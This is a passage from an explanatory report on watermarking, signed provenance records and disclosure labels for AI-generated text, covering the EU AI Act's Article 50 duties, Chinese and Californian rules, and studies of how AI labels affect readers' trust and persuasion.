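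The rest of the record is only as reliable as the signer. A newspaper can state that a reporter wrote the article and an editor checked it, but the signature proves only that the newspaper made the statement. DC Weekly could have signed its made-up stories about Ukraine with its own valid signature. But its operators could not have impersonated an existing newspaper that signs its work without that newspaper's key.

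Copied text usually loses its signature. The signed record of its source is normally attached to a file, such as a PDF or an image, so someone who copies three paragraphs into a post copies only the words. A publisher could hide the record in the text as invisible characters, but retyping or cleaning the text would remove them. If a content farm paraphrases a signed article, the signature does not apply to the new text. A missing signature is therefore not evidence of a dishonest source until most honest publishers sign their work and most platforms preserve the records.

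Companies have made more progress with images. OpenAI combines C2PA records with a watermark in the pixels because, it says, the record carries more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Anthropic attaches signed records to files such as PNG and JPEG images, and marks ordinary text only with a watermark. An image's record shows that Claude made or processed the file, but not who asked for it.

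### Origin is not truth

A watermark or signature does not show whether an article is true, and neither does the result of a machine-writing detector. For example, a translation by Claude carries a watermark even if the original is a reliable newspaper's report, because the model chooses every word.

A watermark also can't show whether a model wrote a text or heavily edited it. Light editing is less of a problem because, as Anthropic points out, a model that only proofreads chooses few words, which leaves little for a detector to find. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude marks text it only proofread, which the law exempts. Content farms that translate and paraphrase whole articles, by contrast, leave nearly all the wording to the model. A watermark's strength roughly follows how much the model wrote, so in this respect it is fairer than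 the detectors that flagged lightly edited scientific abstracts.

Open-weight models present a more serious difficulty because whoever runs one can choose not to watermark its output. Google has published text-watermarking software that anyone running a model can install (InfoQ, 2026), but operators can leave it out. Researchers have also trained models with the watermark built into the weights, so no extra software is needed, but anyone with a copy can train the model further, which can remove the watermark. CopyCop's operators already run their own model and have no reason to mark its output.

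### The European Union's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative systems, to mark generated text so that software can identify it as machine-generated. It also requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, to tell readers when a model has generated or altered a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

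The EU amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) just before these duties began. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year but gave only a short extension for marking. The duty to inform readers started on time.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
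| 2 August 2026 | Both duties begin, but generative systems already on the market get four more months to start marking |
| 2 December 2026 | The extension for those older systems ends |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark detectors work together |

The last date comes from compliancehub.wiki, a website about regulatory compliance. Shared detection could solve part of Hof's problem, but only for the companies that take part.

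The code gives companies practical steps for meeting both duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Around 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by July. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Under the amendment, however, such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so a regulator may still find that a company following the code has broken the law. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

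The code's marking rules do not cover texts of fewer than 200 tokens, as the United Nations University notes. The cutoff makes statistical sense, but it excludes most of what influence operations have asked ChatGPT to write. The typical social media post in Musser's cost model has 40 tokens. An investigator with access to a detector could combine the posts of a suspicious account. If 65% of tokens were favoured, five 40-token posts together would give the same *z* of 4.2 as one 200-token passage, provided that the same model wrote them all with the same key.

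### The exemption for editorial responsibility

A publisher need not tell readers that a text was generated if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish without a label an article written entirely by a model, as Stan observes. The exemption does not apply to the provider's duty, so the same article may still contain a watermark.

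The exemption makes sense if the label is a warning that nobody checked the text. It also avoids discouraging newspapers from using models for routine work. But readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article came from a person, from a model under an editor's supervision, or from an operator who ignores the law.

Content farms will presumably claim the exemption too. Brown Brothers Media credited machine-written stories to an "editorial team", and a regulator would have to show that the team did not review them. This should be possible for a site that publishes 6,000 articles a day, but harder for one that publishes 50. The Commission's guidelines describe the exclusions in much more detail than the act does. Ropes & Gray warns that an exclusion that seems to apply may turn out to be narrower than it looks.

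The duty also depends on the subject. According to Barnes & Thornburg, reports on public health, consumer safety or the economy may count as matters of public interest, but ordinary marketing does not automatically count. The French stories about banknotes and contaminated meat would seem to qualify, though a slideshow about celebrities might not.

For an honest operator, a label costs much less than a review. In the earlier example, a reviewer's check cost $4 per article, while advertising earned half a cent per view, so a label would be cheaper unless it lost the article more than 800 views. A dishonest operator can skip both, and the fine matters only if a regulator can find the owner and collect it.

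### China and California

China requires visible labels more broadly. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other government bodies, took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate text must put a notice or symbol at the beginning or end of the text, or at a suitable point in between. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with information such as the provider's name or code.

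Social media platforms have to look for these labels. If the metadata contains one, the platform tells users that the content is AI-generated. If it doesn't, but the person posting the content declares that a model produced it, the platform tells users that it may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration, but the platform finds other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected. This third category has the same problems as ordinary detectors, and it will often matter for text, because copying a paragraph does not copy its metadata.

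A user can also ask a service for text without the visible label. The service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months. These records let the authorities trace a domestic user, which a watermark of the kind Anthropic uses would not. Unlike the European rules, the Chinese rules contain no general exemption for text that has had editorial review. They hardly affect Chinese operators who use an American chatbot to write posts for foreign platforms.

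California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers images, video and audio from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It does not require marks on text, so a company can comply while leaving machine-written news articles unmarked. The legislature passed the act in 2024 to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026.

### Whether labels change readers' minds

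Labels appear to affect how people judge a source more than how much its arguments persuade them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a machine-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

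The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or their willingness to share it. The "expert AI" label may have sounded like a recommendation, so a plainer one might have more effect. But the result agrees with the earlier finding that general warnings about AI did not protect people from a misleading article.

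*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and participants' willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

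The two results are compatible because a policy message contains reasons that readers can assess without knowing who wrote them, while a headline offers little except a claim and its source. Altay and Gilardi also found that participants took "AI-generated" to mean that a model had written everything without supervision. A newspaper that labels an article because a model helped with one paragraph may therefore lose more trust than it deserves.

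In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2024) found a similar penalty with real machine-written journalism. Americans trusted news less when it had an AI label, even though they did not judge the articles less accurate or less fair. Listing an article's sources largely removed the penalty. Unlike a label alone, such a list also gives readers something to check.

All these experiments measured opinions or intentions, and researchers made sure that participants saw the labels. A small notice at the foot of a page might have no effect because nobody reads it. The experiments also cannot show how people would react after months of seeing labels everywhere.

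Labelling some items may also make people trust the rest more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. In the first study, with 5,271 participants, people who saw the warnings believed those headlines slightly less, but they considered headlines without warnings more accurate than a comparison group did. A second study, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern for sharing. The unwanted effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

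Those labels concerned truth, and it is uncertain how far the effect carries over to labels about AI. The risk is real, though, because the most careful publishers are the most likely to label their articles. Suppose that people wrote 700 of 1,000 articles, and that 5% of these are false. Law-abiding publishers generated and labelled another 240, of which 5% are also false. Operators who ignore the law generated the other 60 without labelling them, and half of these are false. Then 5% of the labelled articles are false, compared with 8.6% of the unlabelled ones. Readers who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would put more trust in the less accurate group.

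### Which operators each measure would reach

How useful a measure is depends on who has to cooperate. The company that runs the model has to add the watermark, the genuine publisher has to sign its text, and the person who publishes the text has to label it.

| Who produces the text | Watermark | Signed source | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established newspaper using a model | Present if its provider marks text and the model chose enough of the words | Likely to adopt it, to protect its name | Usually exempt in the EU if an editor checks the text |
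| Content farm using a company's model | Detectable in long, unedited articles, where the provider marks them | Can sign its own articles or do without | Required in the EU for unreviewed public-interest text, but easy to omit |
| Influence operation using a chatbot | Weak in single posts, stronger across an account | Makes it harder to impersonate publishers that sign | The operators will not add one |
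| Influence operation running its own model | None | Makes it harder to impersonate publishers that sign | The operators will not add one |

Like detectors, watermarks would probably be most useful against careless content farms, because their articles are long, the model chooses most of the words, and nobody edits them. But the programming interface has to add the watermark automatically, as it does with supported Claude models. Operators who would never bother to rewrite an article may still switch to a cheaper model that doesn't watermark its text.

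A watermark is also useful only if someone checks for it. Google holds the key for detecting Gemini's watermark and runs the feed that sends readers to many of these sites, so it could check articles for the mark before recommending them. Its rules do not forbid machine writing, so finding the mark would justify examining a site but not excluding it. Google would still need access to other companies' detectors to recognise text from Claude or ChatGPT.

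Signatures work best against impersonation. Some CopyCop sites posed as French news outlets, and Synthetic Echo used web addresses that imitated ESPN's. If the real outlets signed their articles, a browser or news feed that displayed verified publishers' names could help readers tell them from the imitations. This would not help readers spot an invented local newspaper, which has no original to compare it with. A small genuine newspaper that could not afford to set up signing might look as suspicious as the fake.

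Visible labels mainly affect publishers who already intend to obey the law, and the law exempts many of them. The labelling requirement may still improve the habits of identifiable businesses with assets in Europe, because they must now label an unreviewed article on public affairs, pay somebody to check it, or risk a fine. CopyCop's operators don't face a comparable choice, because they already invent their journalists and could just as easily invent an editor who takes responsibility for the articles.
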